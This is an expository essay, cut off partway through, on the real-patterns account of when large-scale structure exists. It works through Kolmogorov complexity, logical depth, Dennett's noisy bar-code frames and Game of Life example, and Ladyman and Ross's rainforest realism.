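# Real patterns and compression as tests of when large-scale structure exists

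## Levels of description and the measurement of compression

Storms, species, beliefs and markets all consist of many smaller parts, and in principle a physicist could list a storm's parts without mentioning the storm. Some philosophers treat large-scale things as a convenience for observers with limited eyesight and time. Others defend the real patterns view, which holds that a large-scale thing exists if describing the world in terms of it takes less space than listing the parts and still yields correct predictions. Daniel Dennett proposed this view in 1991, and James Ladyman and Don Ross later built a general theory of existence on it. The notion of a shorter description comes from computer science.

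### One gas, two descriptions

We can describe a gas in a closed box by listing the position and momentum of every molecule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains, this takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for momentum. A litre of air has more than 10^22 molecules, so the list would be too long to write down. We can also describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which takes only three numbers.

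The long list is a micro-level description, which gives the state of every smallest part under consideration. Pressure, volume and temperature make up a macro-level description, which uses fewer, larger-scale variables. Two molecules can swap places and momenta without changing the pressure, but the pressure cannot change unless the state of at least one molecule changes. Each micro-level state therefore has exactly one macro-level state, which it shares with many other micro-level states. This many-to-one map is called a coarse-graining, and it sorts the possible arrangements of the molecules into groups that do not overlap.

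A coarse-graining of this sort covers only states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) rightly treats the map on states as independent of the map from micro-level dynamics to macro-level dynamics. For example, sorting gases by their pressure today does not guarantee that this pressure determines their pressure tomorrow.

Anyone can invent a coarse-graining. For example, one could sort gases by the number of molecules whose distance from the left wall, in whole nanometres, is a prime number. Nobody does this, but it is hard to say why. Do the larger units belong to the world, or only to observers who cannot track every part?

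Physicists have argued over a version of this for more than a century, because Boltzmann's definition of entropy depends on how states are sorted into groups. The entropy of a gas is a constant times the logarithm of the size of the group its state belongs to. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) group together all the states that "look macroscopically the same", and they concede that this phrase has no unique precise meaning. They argue that the choice of grouping matters less as the number of particles grows. For a thin gas with very many particles, the entropy is close to a quantity whose formula does not include the boundaries between groups.

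That is a good answer to worries about moving a boundary slightly, but it does not explain why pressure is a better variable than the count of prime distances. Some writers appeal to an objective gap between small and large scales. Frigg places the burden of proof on them in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008). Frigg also points out that Boltzmann's method, which lays a grid over the possible states of a single molecule, works if the grid divides position and momentum but not if it divides energy. Neither a gap between scales nor the limits of human observation accounts for the difference.

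Compression gives a way to compare descriptions without mentioning anyone's eyesight.

### Two strings of a million digits

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare two strings of a million binary digits. One records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The other repeats "01" half a million times. Someone could send a friend the repeating string as the instruction "print '01' half a million times", but would have no real alternative to copying out the coin tosses digit by digit. Dennett calls such a verbatim record a bit map. A pattern is any aspect of the data that allows a description shorter than the bit map, so the repeating string has a pattern and the coin tosses almost certainly have none.

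The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. For the repeating string, the program needs a loop and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write. For the coin tosses, K is about a million bits.

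The "almost certainly" rests on a counting argument set out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008). There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so most strings have no short program. Among all strings of a given length, the fraction that some program can shorten by more than k bits is less than 2^-k. For example, fewer than one in a million strings of a million binary digits can be shortened by more than 20 digits.

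Many strings fall between the two extremes. If the coin is biased and lands heads nine times in ten, a formula from the same chapter gives a K of about 469,000 bits for a million tosses. The string is still mostly unpredictable, but its pattern allows a description less than half as long as the string itself.

Often the interesting comparison is between two pieces of data. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can use y as an input. Suñé and Martínez give the example of a recorded conversation: a program that can consult a library of speech statistics will usually be shorter than one that starts from nothing. The difference is the algorithmic mutual information,

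I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y),

which is the number of bits that having y saves in describing x. Take the coin-toss string and a second string with every digit flipped. Neither compresses by itself. Given one of them, though, a single short instruction produces the other, so their mutual information is about a million bits. As Vitányi's *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) records, the saving is the same in both directions, apart from a term that grows only with the logarithm of the complexities.

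Distant parts of a living thing share a lot of information. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett considers two cells from opposite ends of the same organism. Both carry the same genome, including accidents of evolution that could have gone otherwise, and he puts the mutual information between parts of a higher organism at a hundred million bits or more.

### The choice of language, and why nobody can compute K

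K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. A Java compiler written in Lisp, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a Lisp program for x. So K in Lisp is at most K in Java plus the length of the compiler, and the same argument with the languages swapped gives the reverse bound. The compiler's length is the same whether x has ten digits or a billion.

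Bennett puts the constant at typically a few thousand bits between simple machines, but it can be far larger. In the discussion after his talk, someone asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever the user presses "H". Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call this a simple computer, and that even so, its values of K would differ from a simple machine's by no more than the information content of the genome. Even that difference is negligible for a long enough string, but for a short string the constant can be much larger than K itself, so a claim about the exact K of a ten-digit string means very little. Murray Gell-Mann made the same complaint from the floor, saying that with short messages one has to state the language and the coarse-graining in advance.

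The physicist Wojciech Zurek used the constant to defend coarse-graining. He granted that the observer chooses the coarse-graining, but argued that observers who can communicate easily will agree on which coarse-grainings are simple, and so will nearly agree about entropy. This limits how arbitrary the choice can be, and would count against the prime distances, but it assumes a short translation between the observers' languages.

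A second difficulty is worse for practical purposes: no program can compute K for every string. Suppose somebody had one, ten thousand bits long. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, work out K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds a million. That program would be little more than ten thousand bits long, and it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. So the supposed program cannot exist. (If it were longer than a million bits, a larger threshold would give the same contradiction.)

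People can approach K from above, because the combined length of any compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on K. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi ran several compressors on a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which takes 4,096 bits to store verbatim. Gzip reduced it to 4,008 bits, bzip2 to 3,912, and PPMd, a high-end statistical compressor, to 2,896. A researcher with only gzip would have concluded that the picture contained almost no pattern.

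A short program that prints a string proves that the string has a pattern, but in general nobody can prove that a string has no pattern, because some short program that is still running might eventually print it.

### Running time and logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, regardless of how long the program runs. The digits of π show no obvious regularity, but a short program can print as many of them as needed. Their K is therefore small, and it would be just as small if the program took a thousand years to run.

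Bennett proposed logical depth to measure what K leaves out. The logical depth of an object is the number of steps needed to produce it from its shortest, or nearly shortest, program. The definition includes nearly shortest programs because, as *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts, the shortest program may be only a few bits shorter than a much faster one, and it would be odd if those few bits determined the object's depth. The version in Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) therefore has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is itself compressible by at least s bits. Bennett thinks of programs as rival explanations of the object, and of those s bits as ad hoc assumptions in the quick explanations.

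Both of the million-digit strings are shallow. A fast loop produces the repeating string. A program that copies the digits produces the coin-toss string, and it is fast and about as short as any other program that produces that string.

The largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1 is an example of an object that is simple but deep. This description specifies the number completely, so the number's complexity is low. To get the digits from the description, however, a computer has to factor a 41-digit number, which takes far more steps than printing the answer. The depth is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that factoring has no shortcut. Bennett makes the same reservation about the second million digits of π. Strings of provable depth exist, but they are artificial. The recipe is, roughly, to simulate every computation up to an enormous number of steps and then print the first string that those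 computations are very unlikely to produce. The recipe is short, and by construction no quick program produces the string. Carrying it out would need more time and memory than any physical computer could have.

Depth also differs from age. Isotopes may show that a rock is billions of years old, but the rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. Bennett counts a fossil as deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

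### Lossy compression and the noisy cross

Everything so far has concerned lossless compression, which restores the original exactly, as zip and FLAC files do. Lossy compression gives back something close to the original and discards the rest. Mobile phones compress speech this way. Someone has to decide what "close" means, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that this decision usually amounts to choosing which aspects of the data are relevant. An engineer compressing music puts a low penalty on losing frequencies that people cannot hear, but the penalty would need to be different for a listener that can hear them, such as a bat.

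The macro-level description of a gas is lossy too. Nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from the pressure, volume and temperature.

De Rooij and Vitányi took a small grey picture of a mouse, which occupies 20,480 bits verbatim and 7,995 after lossless compression, and searched for its best approximations at various sizes in bits. The smallest versions showed only rough blocks of light and dark. With more bits the oval of the body appeared, then a hint of the eyes, then the paws. The picture began to look significantly worse only after more than half of the information had been removed. The researchers suspected that the rough blocks were rectangular because their compressor handles rectangles better than circles. The picture is small enough for this effect of the language constant to be visible.

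Lossy compression doesn't show whether the discarded part of the data was worth keeping. A two-part code addresses this by keeping both parts and counting the bits in each. The first part is a model that captures the regularities in the data, and the second is the extra information needed to recover the data exactly.

The picture that gzip compressed poorly was a plain cross in which de Rooij and Vitányi had flipped 377 of the 4,096 pixels at random. Their program, which had no access to the original, searched for simple pictures close to the noisy one. The best model took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in 3 pixels. Restoring the noisy picture also requires a list of the roughly 377 pixels to flip, which takes about 1,810 bits. The total is about 2,070 bits, well below PPMd's 2,896. A cruder method, which flips any pixel that disagrees with at least five of its eight neighbours,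 left 40 pixels wrong, nearly all of them along the edges of the cross, because it uses only neighbouring pixels and cannot represent a straight line.

In general the model is a set S of possible data, and the second part says which member of S is the actual one. If S has |S| members, that takes log₂|S| bits, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + a constant.

*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) describes two extremes at which the model, a set S, is useless. A set of every picture of the right size takes very few bits to describe but captures only the size, while a set containing only the noisy picture includes all its noise. The best model is the simplest one for which the description of S and the index of x within S have a total length close to K(x). What the model leaves out is then noise, in the sense that nothing shorter than a plain index can pick x out of S.

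The gas fits this scheme. Its macro-level state is a set of micro-level states, so it can serve as the model, and the logarithm of the size of that set, which is Boltzmann's entropy up to a constant factor, is the length of the second part. But the entropy again depends on the observer. As Bédard and Bergeron note, someone with better instruments can narrow the gas down to a smaller set and will then calculate a different entropy for the same box. Zurek's remedy was to add the length of the first part, K of the measurement record, to the entropy, so that the extra information in a better-informed observer's record offsets the lower entropy. Ämin Baumeler and Stefan Wolf went further and proposed to define the macro-level state as the simplest adequate model of the micro-level state, which removes the observer from the definition. However, the macro-level state then can't be computed in general,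 and nothing in the definition ensures that it will be pressure, volume and temperature.

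## Dennett's argument that patterns are real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991, *The Journal of Philosophy*) defends a position between the two answers philosophers usually expect when they ask whether beliefs exist. One answer is that beliefs are states that science will find in the head, as it found viruses. The other is that talk of beliefs is a mistake, like talk of banshees. Dennett's stated aim was only to show that the position in between is possibly right about beliefs, because a parallel position is demonstrably right about simpler things.

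Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point with no matter in it, but engineers routinely use it in calculations. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are real. Dennett answered with two more points that are just as well defined. The centre of population of the United States has as many inhabitants to its north as to its south, and as many to its east as to its west. "Dennett's lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. If abstract objects exist at all, the sock centre exists as surely as a centre of gravity does, but only the centre of gravity helps us represent real forces. Dennett therefore set aside whether abstract objects exist in general and asked which of them deserve a place in science.

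Some philosophers think the general question has to come first, but Dennett does not answer it. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he explained that he would feel obliged to address it once specialists agreed about easy cases such as smiles, voices and holes.

The argument about beliefs starts from the fact, accepted by all sides, that people predict one another well by ascribing beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The two other methods are the physical stance, in which one predicts from a thing's physical make-up and physical law, and the design stance, in which one predicts from what its parts are for, assuming that nothing is broken. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) quotes an early definition on which the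 success of the intentional stance is a matter "settled pragmatically", whether or not the object really has beliefs.

The next premise is that nothing can be predicted if everything is random. So if the intentional stance works, there must be some order in the world that it relies on. That leaves open what kind of order it is, and whether finding it is enough to make beliefs real. To answer these questions, Dennett turned to a case with no minds in it.

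### The six frames

Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by printing alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots along every row and adding random noise. Without the noise, this makes five black squares with white gaps between them, a design he called bar code. Frames A and C both have 25% noise, in different places. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) recreates the set and gives the range of noise as 1% in D to 50% in F. Frame D is almost perfect, while F looks like pure speckle. Since 50% noise wipes out the design completely, the percentage must be the share of dots printed in the wrong colour.

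The bit map of a frame takes 900 bits. The alternative is a two-part code: the rule for bar code, then a list of the exceptions. How long is that list? The address of one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of addresses soon becomes expensive. A better method treats the record of right and wrong dots as the tosses of a biased coin. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the record compresses to about 900 × H(p) bits, where

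H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Noise | Wrong dots | Plain list of addresses | Efficient code, 900 × H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The rule adds a small, fixed length to every row, so a plain list is no longer shorter than the bit map once noise reaches just under 10%. For frame A, the list would be more than twice as long as the bit map. Dennett asks for a description that is "suitably encoded", and frame A passes his test only because this allows a more efficient code than the list. That code saves only 170 bits on frame A, minus the length of the rule, although the squares are still easy to see. On frame F it saves nothing, so the rule makes the description slightly longer than the bit map.

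Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test that Tyler Millhouse ran with ordinary image files. He compressed six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each originally 65 KB, and the resulting files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The proviso matters because creatures differ in what they notice. If someone rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anybody could tell it from a random string, though it would be just as compressible. Dennett also argued that a sender cannot transmit frame F in a few bits by sending just the letter "F", because a system of names has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and there are so many that the names would be as long as the bit maps.

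In the same paper, Dennett wrote that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that "indiscernible pattern" sounds self-contradictory for good reason. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that this ties patterns to observers, even though the criterion makes them independent of observers. Dennett replied in 1993 that any sequence that is not mathematically random is recognisable in principle by some observer, "up to and including" the whole universe considered as a single observer. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the link to observers almost empty, because an observer of that kind recognises whatever is compressible.

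The program that made frame F took its noise from a pseudo-random number generator, and as Dennett noted, a short description of such a generator reproduces its output exactly. If the generator, its starting number and the rule together take fewer than 900 bits to write down, then "bar code, with the colours flipped according to this generator's output" is shorter than the bit map. Frame F would then have a real pattern, even though nobody can see the bar code in it. Brons recreated the frames with genuinely random numbers, so that version of F almost certainly has no short description.

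### Jones and Brown place their bets

People do not always want every exception to a pattern. An archivist might want frame A exactly, a printer might care only that it is bar code with 25% noise, and someone else might be content with "bar code". Dennett regards all three interests as legitimate, and he uses two imaginary gamblers to show the consequences.

Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses plain bar code and allows for its many errors when he chooses his odds. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is longer and harder to apply, but it fails only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones points to his winnings, which may exceed Brown's because he can place many bets while Brown is still calculating.

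Betting profit and description length can favor different patterns. Suppose Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots and every bet pays even money. He then gains half a stake per bet on average and Brown gains nine tenths, so Jones earns more if he can place twice as many bets as Brown. But Brown's description is shorter in the long run. Encoding the exceptions takes 0.81 bits per dot for Jones and 0.29 for Brown, a difference of about 470 bits over 900 dots. In a long enough series, this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to state any fixed rule.

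Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, does the same calculation for a string short enough to check by hand: 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01" takes two bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 if each error adds one bit. Repeating the block 01101111 takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. A verbatim copy takes 16. (Repeating 01101110 does better than any of these, with eight bits and no errors.) Once the scoring is fixed, the ranking does not depend on taste. Gładziejewski locates the observer's contribution in how much detail a user can do without, how accurate the predictions have to be and how much computing they are worth.

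Dennett says that evolution and culture have made most of these choices for us, and that scientists make them too. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate, and economists assume perfectly rational traders with perfect information.

Dennett's gamblers introduce a different test. The frames tested whether a pattern makes a record shorter, while the bets test whether it helps predict the next item. Aames (2021), in *Real Pattern Emergence*, uses a fair die to show that a pattern can pass one test and fail the other. If ten throws happen to give ten sixes, "ten sixes" is a shorter description than the full list, but anyone who bets on more sixes will soon lose. (Ten throws take only 26 bits to record, so the choice of description language matters a good deal, but a longer accidental run would make the same point.) The pattern is in the record but is not projectible,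 meaning that it does not support correct predictions about unobserved cases.

A rule can also predict well without shortening the description. Suppose a rule takes 700 bits to state and predicts about 95% of the dots correctly. Specifying the exceptions in one frame takes another 258 bits, for a total of 958. That is longer than the bit map, even though someone could get rich by betting on the rule's predictions. This kind of conflict disappears as data accumulate. A rule that keeps predicting better than chance will eventually shorten the record, because only the exceptions need to be specified.

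Aames proposes that compression should determine whether a pattern is present and prediction whether it is real. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) states what he calls Dennett's Criterion without mentioning compression. He counts a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explanation and reliable prediction. Both proposals improve on Dennett's original wording, which makes compression sufficient for reality and therefore counts the ten sixes as real. They also fit the rest of Dennett's paper better, because when he turns to beliefs he appeals to successful prediction and never estimates the length of a description of anybody's behaviour.

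### Gliders, eaters and a chess player

Dennett used the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway, as an intermediate case between dots and people. It runs without players on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can use this rule to predict every later state without error.

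Some arrangements never change, such as a square of four cells. Three cells in a line flip between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider, a group of five cells, changes shape each tick and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater, a group of cells, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

Nothing moves in the cell-by-cell description, because every cell has a fixed place, but in the description by gliders and eaters, objects persist, travel and meet. Generalisations about these objects need words like "usually", because stray debris can break a glider. Dennett asks whether gliders really move or whether there are only changing cells. He then asks whether we shouldn't at least call the moving patterns real, even if there are only changing cells.

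Enthusiasts have shown that gliders and eaters can serve as parts of a universal computer. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, put the size of a self-reproducing version at about 10^13 cells, which would need a screen three kilometres wide at one millimetre per cell. A universal computer can run a chess program, so some arrangement of cells plays chess against itself. Dennett describes four ways to predict what it will do:

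- apply the rule to every cell;
- follow the gliders and eaters;
- treat the whole as a computer and follow its symbols and machine states;
- treat it as a chess player and work out the best move.

The last, the intentional stance, is by far the quickest, but it carries its own risks because the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine mid-game.

Dennett calls the saving "compression", and gives its scale as the difference between finding a good move in one's head and calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which is something like 10^18 applications of the rule. But this is a saving in computation, and the criterion he stated for the frames was about length. One description can save a lot of computation over another without being much shorter, as a single glider shows. If a glider crosses an empty grid of a million cells for 4,000 ticks, the bit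 map of that history takes four billion bits. Two descriptions are far shorter than the bit map: "a glider starts here, heads south-east and runs for 4,000 ticks", and "these five cells are on, apply the rule 4,000 times", which doesn't mention gliders. Both easily meet the criterion, and length gives little reason to prefer one to the other. But the glider description makes prediction much faster. It takes one division, since 4,000 ticks at four ticks per step puts the glider 1,000 cells down the diagonal. With the cell description, even someone who ignores the empty part of the grid has to apply the rule to about 25 cells at every tick, or 100,000 times in all.

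Predicting the chess player also requires less information, because a chess position fits into fewer than 256 bits, whereas the state of the machine takes about 10^13 bits. So the strongest case for macro-level patterns in the Game of Life rests on how little a predictor needs to observe and compute, but the official criterion includes neither quantity.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, values the Game of Life example but warns against taking it as a model of nature. The grid has a bottom level because somebody programmed one. The cells do not really act on each other, since the computer running the game updates them. Gliders turn up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists have usually found the objects they accept in nature by several independent routes. Temperature, for example, shows up in many different settings. The warning is fair, since the Game of Life shows that a macro-level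 description can be enormously useful in a world whose micro-level laws are completely known, but not that beliefs are patterns of this kind.

### Where the pattern of belief might be

Jerry Fodor thought that ordinary talk of beliefs succeeds because the brain contains sentences in a language of thought. On this view, people who ascribe beliefs are seeing a clean inner process through a layer of noise. Dennett calls this position "industrial-strength Realism" and concedes that his own frames are an example of it, because the program first printed a perfect bar code and then added noise to it.

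For that reason, Brons argues that the frames should be read differently from how Dennett made them. In the case of belief, the noisy frame comes first, and the bar code is an idealisation that an observer finds in it.

Dennett made a second set of frames to show how that could happen. He scattered black dots around five centres so that each cluster faded out gradually. Then he repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the picture and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp edges. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart, because the new edges often fall a dot or two away from the exact multiples of ten. Dennett argues that someone who knows this may still sensibly describe both sets as bar code.

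Dennett thinks beliefs become sharply distinct in a similar way, because speech puts the complicated, continuous activity of the brain into separate words. Selection can also produce order that isn't written down anywhere. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a person might likewise reason well without any rules of reasoning in the head.

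This is an alternative to Fodor's explanation, but Dennett did not claim to refute Fodor. He claimed only that belief talk can succeed without sentences in the brain. This seems right, since the second set of frames has the pattern without the hidden template.

Dennett argued that a pattern of this kind can be a cause, though it might seem too insubstantial to be one. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means will alter the crowd more than changing its typeface. In his view, anyone who can vary the meaning and watch the crowd respond has found a cause, whether or not a strict law connects the two.

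### Two interpretations of Ella

Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that beliefs are patterns in behaviour and not items in the head. Davidson compared two interpretations that both fit the same person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett, however, thought that such interpretations could differ in substance.

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have a full account of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts are compact and have predicted well over the years, but they idealise her differently. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett argues that her suicide would not show that Brown's account is better, because Jones could attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. In the last seconds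 the evidence would favour Brown, but only for someone who had stopped asking what Ella believes in general and started examining details that both men had agreed to ignore.

The example depends on each man winning some of the disputed cases, with no pattern in the wins that would let either of them improve his account. Suppose they disagree on one yes-or-no prediction in ten, each wins half of those, and they are right 95% of the time when they agree. Each man is then right about 90.5% of the time. But a third person who has both accounts can tell which predictions are no better than a coin toss, which neither man can tell alone. That person can bet heavily on the predictions where the men agree and skip the others. So two such accounts together always allow a better forecast than either does alone, unless the men do no better than chance even when they agree.

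The third person's forecast combines two incompatible accounts of what Ella believes with a record of where they clash. It is therefore not itself an account of her beliefs, and it does not restore a single truth about her. It does show that Brown and Jones were both wrong to be confident about the suicide, and that their disagreement is information about Ella.

Dennett accepted that the case makes him less of a realist than Davidson. He wrote that there could be two different and equally real patterns, with no deeper fact about which of them gives Ella's actual beliefs, and that the choice between them would be up to the observer. But the observer does not choose how well an interpretation predicts, and some interpretations are bad, such as one that can explain why Ella pulled the trigger only by supposing that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil. So the example is compatible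 with realism about patterns, though it undermines the assumption, which some people reasonably expect realism about beliefs to support, that there must be exactly one correct list of a person's beliefs.

Dennett called his position "mild realism" at the time, but he ended the paper by declining to say whether it was a kind of realism at all. Two years later he described the name as at least a tactical mistake. Wallace goes further, arguing that anyone who sorts patterns into real ones and mere ones has already granted that all of them exist. He adds that if "real" just means "useful", a scientist who calls a pattern real adds nothing to using it. For physics, Wallace instead treats the mathematical relation between the theories as basic and the question of what exists as secondary.

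### Rorty, Churchland and the cost of detail

Richard Rorty doubted that any kind of realism could explain why talk about beliefs succeeds. As Dennett reconstructs the view, the success might be something that the players of a popular game agree to see in one another. Dennett called this view "irrealism", a label he later admitted was unjust to Rorty. He replied that astrology also has devoted players and an elaborate system of patterns. Yet nobody, he argued, has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that success is just popularity. It relies entirely on the predictive test, because compression alone might not rule out astrology. Astrologers' records might contain chance regularities that allow them to be shortened a little.

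Paul Churchland agreed that belief talk predicts well, but he expected neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better that people would stop using belief talk, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett granted that a finer description must eventually predict more of what belief talk treats as noise. But the finest description, a neuron-by-neuron bit map, would take so much work to use that hardly anyone would want it. To predict from it that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, one would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and then every signal from the eye to the muscles.

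This argument is convincing against the bit map. But Churchland was betting on a theory between the bit map and folk psychology, as philosophers call everyday talk of beliefs and desires. It would have far fewer variables than there are neurons and make far fewer errors than folk psychology. Nobody can object that such a theory is too unwieldy until somebody has seen it. Dennett conceded that it was "not an impossibility" and offered to discuss odds, so he too was relying on a hunch on this point.

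Saving computation is also a reason to use a description, and Churchland could accept that reason without believing in beliefs. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics because it makes calculations easier, and that doesn't settle whether there is a force of gravity. Dennett had a better reply available in the story of the gamblers. When Brown finds a regularity in the noise, the bar code is still in the frame, and Jones keeps winning. In the same way, a superior pattern in the brain would not by itself remove the inferior one in behaviour. One could object that this reply counts as real every pattern that helps anyone at all, but it does not depend on how much anyone can compute. The argument from saved computation does, so it fails for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Even so, as Wallace recalls, Dennett held that alien scientists who could predict people atom by atom would be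 missing something if they never noticed that the intentional stance gives much simpler predictions.

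## Ladyman and Ross's rainforest realism

Dennett let the observer decide how much error to accept in a pattern, and he declined to say whether his position was a kind of realism. The philosopher Don Ross wanted a firmer answer. His paper *Rainforest Realism: A Dennettian Theory of Existence* (2000) extended Dennett's account of patterns from beliefs to existence in general. Ladyman sums up the view he and Ross defend in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) as "to be is to be a real pattern". The book combines Ross's extended account with a theory of fundamental physics in which structure is basic and individual objects are not.

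### The desert and the rainforest

The slogan adapts one by Dennett's teacher W. V. Quine, "to be is to be the value of a bound variable". Roughly, if our best overall theory, written in formal logic, contains a sentence of the form "there is an x such that x is an electron", we should accept that electrons exist. Quine thought such a theory would need only physical objects and sets of them. He liked this bareness, which he compared to a desert landscape.

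Ladyman objects that the desert excludes most of what scientists study, even in physics. It may be empty. Physicists agree that their most basic current theories, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, are incomplete, so someone who believes only in what the final theory mentions can't yet believe in anything. Franklin and Robertson (2021), in *Emerging into the Rainforest*, add that debates over whether viruses exist were about the quality of the evidence, and nobody asked whether viruses were fundamental.

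Applying Quine's test to all the sciences at once doesn't work either, because they don't share a single set of objects. Ladyman's example is an iron bar. In continuum mechanics the bar is continuous matter, while in the atomic-lattice model it consists of particles and bonds. A theory that asserted both without qualification would contradict itself.

Ross's rainforest includes viruses, trout and markets as well as electrons. It differs from the jungle of Alexius Meinong, who admitted objects such as the golden mountain. Varzi (2014) notes in *Realism in the Desert* that philosophers usually contrast Meinong's jungle with Quine's desert. Franklin and Robertson test the rainforest's limits with the trout-turkey, an object that philosophers invented by joining the front half of a trout to the back half of a turkey. Anyone who wants to include trout and turkeys but exclude trout-turkeys needs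 a criterion for which objects exist.

### Existence at a scale

Ladyman and Ross deal with the iron bar by making existence relative to scale. At the scale of a bridge there is continuous iron, and at the scale of a billionth of a metre there are atoms with gaps between them. Wallace describes fluids in the same way. Physicists talk about a fluid when they discuss large-scale behaviour and about atoms when they discuss small-scale behaviour, but not normally about both at once. (He allows exceptions, such as a subatomic particle that leaves a trail in the vapour of a cloud chamber.)

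Scale here covers time, energy and the number of parts as well as length. The pressure of a gas, for example, is an average over a volume and a short time. It can move a piston, which the arrangement of the molecules at a single instant cannot do. A few particles in a huge container are not a gas. Yet the gas astronomers study in space is thinner than the best laboratory vacuum, so whether a region contains a gas depends on the scale at which we consider it.

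James Clerk Maxwell had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. He called a body a material particle if one can neglect the distances between its parts for the purposes of an investigation, so even a planet can be a particle. Ladyman argues that the investigator's purposes still don't decide what exists, because the world limits which descriptions work. Classical mechanics, for example, doesn't work for electrons, whatever an investigator wants.

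He also accepts that many boundaries are vague. Geologists agree on the major tectonic plates, but the total number depends on how they define a plate, and the concept of a plate doesn't imply an edge that is exact to the millimetre.

Relativity to scale removes the contradiction in the iron bar, but it doesn't exclude the trout-turkey, because the trout-turkey is about as big as a trout. The definition of a real pattern is meant to exclude it.

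### The definition

Ladyman and Ross use "pattern" for any arrangement at all, even a random string, so everything depends on the word "real". Let R be the candidate. In paraphrase, R is real if and only if:

1. R is projectible; and
2. for at least one pattern D, a model of R carries information about D in an encoding of lower logical depth than D's bit map, and no physically possible device could project D by using some other real pattern that is less deep than R.

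One thing projects another if someone can calculate the second from the first. The present positions and velocities of some planets project the later position of one of them. R is projectible if it supports such calculations for many cases that nobody has observed. This requirement excludes accidents such as a run of ten sixes. It is also meant to exclude a computer that stores only the single rule "given this input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez point out that demanding many cases doesn't exclude such a computer, because someone can join all the inputs into one long input and all the outputs into one long output. They would rather require that the calculation run on a general-purpose computer too simple to have the answers built in.

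The word "model" lets in patterns that nobody can inspect directly, such as the interior of the Sun.

R has to carry information about D, but it does not have to reproduce it. Suñé and Martínez illustrate why with CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the base C is followed by G unusually often. Geneticists study these islands closely, but no one could write out the genome from a complete map of them. Requiring full reconstruction would exclude nearly every pattern that scientists care about, while requiring only some information about D excludes only what has no bearing on anything else.

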